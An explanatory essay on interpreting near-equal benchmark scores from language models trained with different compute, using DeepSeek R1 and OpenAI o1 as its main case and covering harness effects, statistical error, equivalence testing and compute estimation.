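# Interpreting Similar Benchmark Scores from Models Trained with Different Compute

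## What people infer from equal scores

Two AI language models often score within a point of each other on the same test even though one developer used far more computation for training than the other. People tend to conclude that the models are equally capable, that the one trained with less computation was trained with better methods, and that the amount of computation matters less than everyone thought. All of this can be true, but each conclusion needs evidence beyond the two scores.

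The best-known case dates from January 2025. On the 20th of that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) advertised "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed the September before. In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the company set its own results beside figures for o1 that it took from OpenAI's reports. Some of them run as follows, in per cent:

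| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for high-school students | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems of mixed difficulty | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software engineering problems | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
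| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The AIME gap is less than a fifth of one problem out of thirty, while the SimpleQA gap is 17 points. Public discussion was mostly about the benchmarks where the models score about the same.

The reported cost was small. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training of R1's base model at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. A revised version of the R1 paper reported another $294,000 for the reasoning training. Outsiders can only guess how much compute o1 used. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for R1 and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

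Investors sold technology shares on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI training, fell just under 17% and lost $593 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and the Philadelphia semiconductor index 9.2%. The article quotes Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, who said that if the method really was cheaper, it "could mean less demand for chips" and less need for power plants and large data centres.

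### Benchmarks, training compute and scaling laws

Researchers compare models by giving them a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AIME 2024, for instance, consists of thirty problems from an American mathematics competition, each with a whole-number answer that a program can mark. Whoever runs a benchmark also chooses the prompt wording, the tools the model may use, the maximum answer length and the marking code. Together, these make up the harness. DeepSeek let R1 write up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, gave it each AIME problem 64 times, and reported the average.

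Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds it text token by token and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule of thumb that analysts still use: about six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for working out the correction. A model with 10 billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Developers first pre-train a model on large amounts of general text, then use post-training to shape its reasoning, skills and behaviour. R1 is a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3, plus a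 good deal of post-training.

More training compute has tended to improve models predictably. Kaplan's group measured each model's loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the text that actually follows. They found that loss fell as compute to the power −0.05, provided the developer divided the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). A model with a loss of 3.00, which corresponds to giving the right next token a typical probability of 5%, would have a loss of 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times, and 2.12 with a thousand times. A loss of 2.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 12%.

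Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. The general form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which loss cannot fall: L = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where C is compute, L∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants fitted to data. The book warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes, so the law is a local empirical model, not a theorem. Because the exponent is small, a loss only 5% lower on the 2020 curve takes nearly three times the compute, so two results that look almost the same can require very different amounts of compute.

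Researchers have disagreed about how well compute predicts benchmark scores, as distinct from loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a simple law to accuracy on twelve benchmarks, in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute. When they fitted it on smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, the average error was about two percentage points. But they held the recipe fixed, with one architecture, one data mixture and one ratio of tokens to parameters for the main fit. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites several recent papers in which such forecasts fail under realistic constraints. Two companies' models are trained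 with different recipes, so a single curve may not fit both.

Algorithmic progress is a change in training methods or data that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. The name is a little misleading, since Epoch AI, in an introduction to the subject, also counts better data and suspects that it accounts for most of the gain. Reasoning training is a recent example. Epoch AI attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to reasoning training rather than to much more training compute.

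In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei uses a made-up curve to show how scaling and algorithmic progress fit together. A $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If someone then finds a method that is twice as efficient, the whole curve shifts, and reaching 40% costs $5 million instead of $10 million. The compute-equivalent gain is 2, because the older method needs twice the compute for the same result. The newer model's effective compute is its actual compute times that gain, so the $5 million model has the same effective compute as a $10 million model trained with the older method.

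Real gains can be larger at some compute scales than at others. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper proposed a better way to divide compute between model size and data than the one recommended in 2020. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that switching to the new division gave developers a 1.75-fold gain at the scale of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and a 4-fold gain at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM.

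### The inference in steps

With these terms the argument that people drew from R1 and o1 comes apart into five steps.

1. *The scores are equal.* This assumes that both developers ran the test in the same way, and that the scores are precise enough for a small gap to mean something.

2. *So the capabilities are equal.* A capability is something nobody observes directly; one estimates it from results on tasks. The step assumes that the tasks are hard enough to separate the models, that they represent the wider ability in question, and that neither developer prepared its model for this test more than the other did.

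3. *One model took far less compute.* Here the assumption is that the two figures count the same things. A developer's published cost for one final training run and an outsider's guess at a competitor's total are different quantities.

4. *So the cheaper model's methods are better.* This treats compute and methods as the only two sources of capability, so that whoever had less of one must have had more of the other. A developer can also borrow. It can reimplement a rival's ideas, or train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), and then part of the saving rests on somebody else's large training run. Timing counts too, because a model finished later can draw on more of what the field has learned.

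5. *So large compute is less necessary.* This assumes that developers want some fixed level of capability and will stop buying chips once they can reach it cheaply. It also assumes that the better method does not itself work best at large scale.

One can accept the early steps and reject the later ones, as an Epoch AI analysis of R1's training did in early 2025. It found DeepSeek's cost figures plausible and noted that o1 led on six of the eleven results that DeepSeek quoted for both models, a nearly even split. Its author expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, since labs tend to publish benchmarks that favor their own models, but thought the two comparable for most uses. He still guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. If o1's developer had kept its own efficiency gains private, matching o1 at lower cost would not put DeepSeek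 ahead of what that developer could do by January 2025.

Amodei's essay disputes the last step. He argues that companies that find a twofold efficiency gain spend more on training, because a more capable model is so valuable that they put the savings into building one. On his curve, the method that reaches 40% for $5 million would reach about 46% for $10 million, so a company that wants the best model still has a reason to spend the larger sum. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, so he had an interest in the conclusion. Whether savings raise or lower total spending depends on how much buyers value the extra six points, which benchmark scores don't measure.

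### Other explanations of a match

Better methods are one reason a model trained with less compute might match the score of one trained with more. There are at least seven other reasons, and several can apply at once.

Two models may get equal scores by chance. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model's score changes from one run of a test to the next. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) includes repeated runs of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, whose single-run scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 56.7 to 80.0. Two models of quite different ability could easily get the same score when single runs vary that much. With more runs and more questions, their averages would settle at different values.

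It may be that the test is too easy to separate the models. The scores of 97.3 and 96.4 on MATH-500 differ by four or five questions in 500, and where both models get nearly everything right there is little room for a stronger one to show its strength. Harder questions of the same kind would pull the scores apart. (A test on which both models score near zero has the same defect, and there the remedy is easier questions.)

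Two models can also tie because one developer used a more helpful prompt, allowed tools or marked more leniently. Running both models again in a single harness will break a tie that came from these differences in testing.

The compute figure reported for the model trained with less may leave out failed runs, experiments, and compute used to generate training data or to train another model it learned from. Test results can't show whether anything was left out, so checking requires a count of compute that covers the same items for both developers. If the difference in compute shrinks when the omitted items are included, there is less of an efficiency gain to explain.

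A model can also make up for less training with more inference compute, the operations it uses while answering. It may reason at greater length, or make many attempts and submit the most common answer. Nvidia made this point on the day its shares fell, calling DeepSeek's model "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling" in a statement quoted in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Readers can check for this by comparing how each model's score changes with the number of tokens it may write. If the model that was cheaper to train ties only when it writes several times as much, its developer has moved some of the cost from training to use.

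The remaining two explanations are easy to confuse because in both, the tie is real but overstates how similar the models are. The developer may have trained the model on the test's questions and answers by accident (contamination), or deliberately drilled it on very similar problems. Or the test may be too narrow, and two models that are equally good at competition mathematics may differ in factual knowledge or on long software projects. New questions of the same kind, written after both developers finished training, can help distinguish these explanations. A model that memorised the old questions will score lower on the new ones. If the models still tie on new mathematics problems but not on other kinds of task, that suggests the test was too narrow. Heavy drilling on one style of problem can produce the same pattern, though, and ruling it out requires knowledge of the training data.

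The most direct evidence for better methods would come from training models with each developer's recipe on equal compute, ideally at several sizes, and testing them under the same conditions. Models trained with the better recipe would score higher, and the gap between the two recipes' curves of score against compute would measure the gain. Outsiders can almost never do this with frontier models, because developers keep their recipes secret and training runs cost millions of dollars, so they mostly have to rule out the other explanations instead.

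## Checking that the two scores are equal

A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model, and changing only how answers are marked can more than double it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) tested one model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from the model's text. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical text. This result covers only one model and one task, but the change is much larger than the gaps people usually treat as ties.

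### Test conditions

Prompt wording matters less for reasoning models than it once did. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and several settings for how randomly the model picks its tokens. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, about the same spread as repeated runs of a single set-up.

Tools matter much more. On SWE-bench Verified, a model must navigate and edit a code repository using the tools its harness provides. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot. R1 and o1 were 0.3 points apart on this benchmark.

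Token limits lower a score by cutting the model off before it reaches an answer. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and some companies that host it set lower limits. Epoch AI also found companies that returned empty or truncated answers, and one that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so all three levels performed the same. Faults like these mostly affect open-weight models, which many companies host, and can make an open-weight model look worse than a closed model it actually ties with.

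The largest recent example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model must work out by playing. In *Results*, ARC Prize, which built the benchmark, lists a November 2026 score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That run used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

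The two harnesses differ in what the model remembers. On the standard one, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the earlier part of a conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for an earlier version of the model, from September, at each level of reasoning effort:

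| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 points on the standard harness and by about three on the adapter. The adapter runs also cost less ($17,332 against $26,098 at maximum effort) because the model could reuse its earlier work.

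A change of harness can also reverse the order of two models. ARC Prize's list shows GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 nearly tied, at 100% and 97.7%. But Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, which is nearly nine points ahead of Astra. Similarly, only part of the rise from GPT-5.6's 7.8% in July to GPT-6's 99.95% in September came from a better model. A reader could easily miss this because the list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. The 7.8% came from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the official harness, so the model did improve enormously, but by less than the listed scores suggest.

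OpenAI objected to the July score and reran its model with retained reasoning and condensed context. It says these two settings tripled the model's ARC-AGI-3 scores, and it argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize had kept its harness generic to make comparisons fair, and it now reports the two conditions separately. Someone choosing a model to use will care more about the adapter score. The standard harness seems better suited to arguing from equal scores to better training, since part of the adapter's advantage comes from memory management. But the standard harness isn't neutral, because a model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more when the harness discards it.

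Ordinary differences in set-up also affect scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and noted that its own SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', "likely due to system prompt, scaffolding, and token budget differences". (Scaffolding is the part of the harness that lets a model take actions.) CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek's model and 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using the same agent software and token budget for both, so the five-point gap is informative even if both scores are low. Comparing CAISI's 74% with a figure from Anthropic's own announcement would be much less informative.

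### Who ran the test

The safest comparison uses two scores from one independent evaluator who ran both models in the same harness. A 2026 audit of 17 benchmarks used to compare open-weight models with closed ones found that six fully met this standard. Epoch AI runs three (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME), and the makers of WeirdML, SimpleBench and the METR time-horizon tests run their own. Four others (GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and Terminal-Bench) depend largely on scores that developers reported or submitted, and the remaining seven fall in between. About 70% of the GSM8K scores came from developers' technical reports, which used different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. An AI model did the audit's research in one pass of web searching per benchmark, so some of the verdicts may be wrong.

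DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with o1 mixed scores from its own runs with OpenAI's published figures, and this is still common. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 94.3% on AIME 2026 for a model with 3 billion parameters and list 94.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion. They ran their own model 64 times and marked its answers with a rule-based checker and a second language model. They took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, where the marking may have been stricter or looser.

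### Error from the choice of questions

Even if the conditions did match, a score of 94.3% on thirty problems still depends on which problems the examiners set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. When answers are marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.943 and n = 30, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points.

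People usually calculate a 95% confidence interval by going about two standard errors either side of the score. Here that interval would extend to nearly 103%, which is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it usually underestimates the error. One alternative the paper recommends, the Wilson interval, gives about 80% to 99% for a single run with this score.

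Averaging 64 runs helps, by an amount that depends on how the model's failures are spread over the problems. Miller splits the variance into two parts:

SE² = (V_questions + V_answers / K) / n

V_questions measures how much the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem, V_answers measures how much its result on a given problem varies from run to run, and K is the number of runs. If the model had the same 94.3% chance on every problem, V_questions would be zero and 64 runs would cut the standard error from 4.2 points to 0.5. If it always solved some problems and always failed the rest, every run would give the same score and averaging them would not reduce the error. A more realistic model might solve 26 of the problems every time and the other four 57% of the time. V_questions would then be 0.021 and V_answers 0.033, and 64 runs would cut the standard error from 4.2 points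 to 2.7. More runs would lower it almost no further, so reducing it would require adding new problems.

The remaining 2.7 points matter if the claim covers more than the questions in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For the model just described, the standard error on these thirty problems alone is only 0.4 points. But a claim that two models are equally good at competition mathematics is about problems in general, so the larger figure applies.

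Miller's formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this using real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

A reader who has only the two published averages must calculate the standard error of their difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, R1 scored 49.2% and o1 scored 48.9%. If each model tried each problem once, the standard error is 2.2 points for each score and 3.2 points for the difference. The 95% interval for R1's lead runs from −5.9 to +6.5 points, so either model could still be several points better.

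Results for each problem allow a sharper comparison. An unusually hard set of problems drags both models down, so much of the error cancels when one subtracts their scores problem by problem:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the two models tend to fail on the same problems. With right-or-wrong marking and nearly equal averages, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n), where d is the share of problems that only one model solved. If d were 15% for R1 and o1, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and the interval would shrink to between −3.1 and +3.7. Calculating d requires both models' results on each problem, so averages copied from a rival's report aren't enough.

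Pairing works best together with repeated runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that solve about half of them. The right-hand column shows how large a gap has to be to count as significant at the usual 5% level:

| Comparison | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|
| Separate averages, one run | 11 |
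| Separate averages, many runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 8 |
| Paired, many runs | 2–4 |

The combination does so well because averaging reduces the random variation in the models' answers. Wang found, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, that this variation usually contributes more to a paired difference than the choice of questions does.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

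A significance test checks whether the data rule out equal ability. If it finds no difference, the benchmark may just have had too few questions to detect one. In an example with plausible numbers, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

Epoch AI had this problem when it compared its own GPQA Diamond runs with scores that eight developers had reported or endorsed. It found no significant differences and concluded that the scores mostly agree, but its standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points. Meta reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and Epoch AI measured 67.0%, with a standard error of 2.8, so Meta could have overstated the score by five points without the difference being significant. The eight gaps together are more reassuring, because they average 0.7 points and in two cases the developer's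 score was lower than Epoch AI's.

To show that two models are equal, an evaluator has to start from the hypothesis that they differ and try to reject it. Before seeing any results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out that model A is worse than B by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that it is better by that much. If both succeed at the 5% level, the models are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the margin.

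For R1 and o1 on SWE-bench Verified, the published averages give a 90% interval of −4.9 to +5.5 points for the difference in scores, which is too wide to show that the scores are within five points of each other. If we had paired results for each task and the models' outcomes differed on 15% of tasks, the interval would be −2.5 to +3.1, which is narrow enough to show that the scores are within five points but not within two.

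The number of questions needed follows from the same quantities:

n = (1.645 + z)² × d / m²

Here m is the margin and z sets the chance that two truly equal models pass. An 80% chance requires z = 1.28, because equal models have to pass both one-sided tests. Singh's tables of required question numbers use z = 0.84, which gives a 60% chance rather than the stated 80%. Using 1.28 instead raises every number in the tables by about 39%. With 15% disagreement and one run per model, a five-point margin then needs about 510 questions, a two-point margin 3,200 and a one-point margin 12,800. AIME has thirty problems a year, so testing a two-point margin would take more than a century of its problems. Averaging many runs lowers the requirement because it removes the disagreements that come from luck.

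Singh's own data come from compressed models, which are copies that store their parameters less precisely so that they are cheaper to run. Of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a task, 145 showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. The median disagreement across all 1,707 was 12%. Models from different companies probably disagree more often, so checking that their scores are equal would take more questions. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

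### Scores near the ceiling

When a model answers every question correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its ability is known exactly. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100% on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems. A system that solves a share r of all such problems will solve six random ones with probability r⁶. That probability is 5% when r = 0.61, so a perfect score is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true solve rate as low as about 61%. The Wilson interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend also starts at 61%.

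Two perfect scores can therefore come from systems with quite different success rates. One that solves 95% of such problems gets all six about three times in four, and one that solves 65% does so about one time in thirteen. The 61% is only a rough guide, because the Olympiad's organisers choose problems to cover several fields and levels of difficulty rather than drawing them at random, but it does show that six successes are weak evidence of how a system would do on the next sixty problems.

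Large tests have a ceiling too. On SMT 2025, a set of contest mathematics problems, CAISI measured 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 96% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The scores differ by only three points, but DeepSeek's model made four times as many errors. The odds of solving a problem were 99 to 1 for GPT-5.5 and 24 to 1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a ratio of about four.

CAISI combines results from different tests using a statistical model in which that ratio stays the same however hard the questions are. If this holds, GPT-5.5 would solve 80% of a set of problems hard enough that DeepSeek's model solved only half, and the gap would grow from three points to thirty. Real models don't follow the rule exactly, since each has its own strong and weak subjects. Harder questions would also make the gap much easier to detect. With 100 questions and unpaired scores, the difference between 96% and 99% is 1.4 standard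 errors, which chance could easily produce, while the difference between 50% and 80% is nearly five.

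## Checking what the training compute figures count

Even when two scores really are equal, any claim about efficiency also depends on the compute figures, which are usually much less certain than the scores. Most developers of closed models don't publish these figures, and a published figure often covers only the last stage of development.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The preferred method is to count operations with the rule of thumb from scaling-law research, six operations per parameter per token. For many recent models, the count uses only the active parameters, those that process a given token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In 58 of its 61 layers, one shared expert processes every token, and a small scoring function picks the eight experts that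 best suit the token from 256 others. Those 256 experts per layer hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses eight of the 256, or about 20 billion parameters across all layers, plus the 17 billion that every token uses, which gives 37 billion active parameters.

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

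Someone who put in all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million H800 chip-hours for pre-training, out of 2.788 million in total. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI puts the H800's peak speed for such arithmetic at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, assuming the plug-in-card version of the chip. At that speed, pre-training would have performed 1.45 × 10²⁵ operations.

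The analyst must still guess the utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, which exchange data more slowly than the H100s sold in the United States. These rates give 2.2 to 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the operation count. Using the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes as typical of large runs would give 4.4 to 7.3 × 10²⁴, which is too high. Because the result depends so much on the guess, Epoch AI counts operations whenever it knows enough about a model to do so.

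Epoch AI also gives V3's utilisation as 23%, but it calculated this from the operation count, so it can't confirm that count. Both methods also use numbers that DeepSeek published. Their agreement shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, which is some evidence, but not proof, against the suspicion in early 2025 that the company had understated its costs.

### How much more compute o1 took than R1

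R1's total training compute is V3's compute plus the compute used for R1's reasoning training. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the reasoning training at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which brings the total to roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each training step, and assumed 65,536 (64 answers to each of 1,024 questions) based on DeepSeek's earlier work.

The guess was much too high. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives 32 questions per step with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per step. Over the 10,400 steps that produced R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, that makes 5.3 million answers, about a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed. The reported cost also implies less compute. At $2 an hour, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours. Utilisation is low in this kind of training, and at the 1% to 10% that Denain and Wu use in their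 simulation, those hours come to between 0.8 × 10²² and 8 × 10²² FLOP. Reasoning training therefore added at most a few per cent to V3's compute, and R1's total is probably nearer 3.4 × 10²⁴ than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This changes the comparison with o1 only slightly, but it matters a lot to anybody who uses R1 to judge how much compute reasoning training needs.

The figure for o1 is much weaker, because OpenAI has not published the model's size, training data or chip-hours. Epoch AI gets 4 × 10²⁵ by assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training was small. But GPT-4o's compute is also unknown, so Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute it knew, and read off how much compute would normally produce GPT-4o's scores. This gave the figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ in its list of large models.

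This makes it circular to use the figure to compare efficiency. The method assumes that GPT-4o was about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was unusually efficient or wasteful. If a developer uses compute unusually well, the method will overestimate that developer's compute. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to analyze how benchmarks relate to compute. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the worst errors was for DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, which took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and which the method put at 4.6 × 10²⁴.

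Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's 2024 spending gives a wider range. It puts GPT-4o's training compute between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumes that turning it into a reasoning model added between 1% and 30%. Combining the extremes gives 1.0 to 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, or 2.5 to 19 times R1's compute, depending also on which total one uses for R1. We can therefore be fairly confident that R1 took less compute than o1, but the usual estimate of a tenfold difference could be too low by a factor of two or too high by a factor of four.

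Compute estimates are uncertain even for better-documented models. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" when it is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of three. If two such estimates have independent errors, their ratio is accurate only to within a factor of about five (3 to the power √2). Two models whose "confident" estimates differ threefold could therefore have been trained with the same amount of compute.

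### Parameter count, price and dollar cost

Parameter count is a poor substitute for training compute, although people often use it because it is more visible. It doesn't reflect how much data a model was trained on or how many of its parameters are active for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 has two-thirds more parameters but took less than a tenth of the compute.

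The price customers pay is no better as a guide to training compute. At launch, R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, a 27-fold difference. Epoch AI attributed this mostly to profit margins, since DeepSeek was selling close to cost and OpenAI was not. Prices also reflect the cost of running the model, which depends on its size and how much text it generates.

The dollar cost of training is a better measure of compute, but it also depends on factors that don't change the number of operations. Denain and Wu allow for rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, at which V3's training would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. An H800 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit can pay less for the same FLOP. Chip utilisation is so low in reinforcement learning that each dollar spent on R1's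 reasoning training bought between a twentieth and half as many operations as a dollar spent on pre-training V3.

### What a headline figure leaves out

Experiments are the largest omission. The V3 report describes eight trial runs that tested two design choices, each at two model sizes. Four runs trained models with 2.4 billion active parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens, and four trained models with 20.9 billion active parameters on 540 to 578 billion tokens. The eight runs took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-operations rule, or 11% of the compute used to pre-train V3. This total covers only the trials that DeepSeek published.

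The share is much larger for whole companies. Denain and Wu compared three developers' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, spent $141 million and $216 million over one-year periods, of which final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3%, respectively. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If final runs made up a share of DeepSeek's spending in the same range, the total corresponding to V3's $5.6 million final run would be $25 million to $58 million.

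These percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one video model and falls to 12.2% without it. The percentages also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of operations is probably smaller than their share of spending.

Experiments especially complicate comparisons between a leader and a follower. A company that can read about a rival's successes, or just knows that something is possible, can skip many failed attempts. It may then use less compute in total, even if its final run is no more efficient. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found weak evidence at best. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's.

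Compute for the final training run and total compute can move in opposite directions, as they did at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times more on pre-training than on post-training. Reasoning training changed this, because tripling the small post-training budget could improve a model at least as much as tripling the pre-training budget. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of old-style post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind.

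OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that the company was under competitive pressure to release something and lacked the extra time, problems to train on and compute for experiments that a larger model needs, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller one. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Someone who looked only at the final training runs would conclude that OpenAI had found a way to develop models with less compute.

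Neither model's compute is public, and GPT-4.5 also shows that estimates based on scores can be wrong. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and other evidence that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that comes to between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The list based partly on benchmark scores gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below that entire range. One would expect such an underestimate for a model whose scores were low for its compute.

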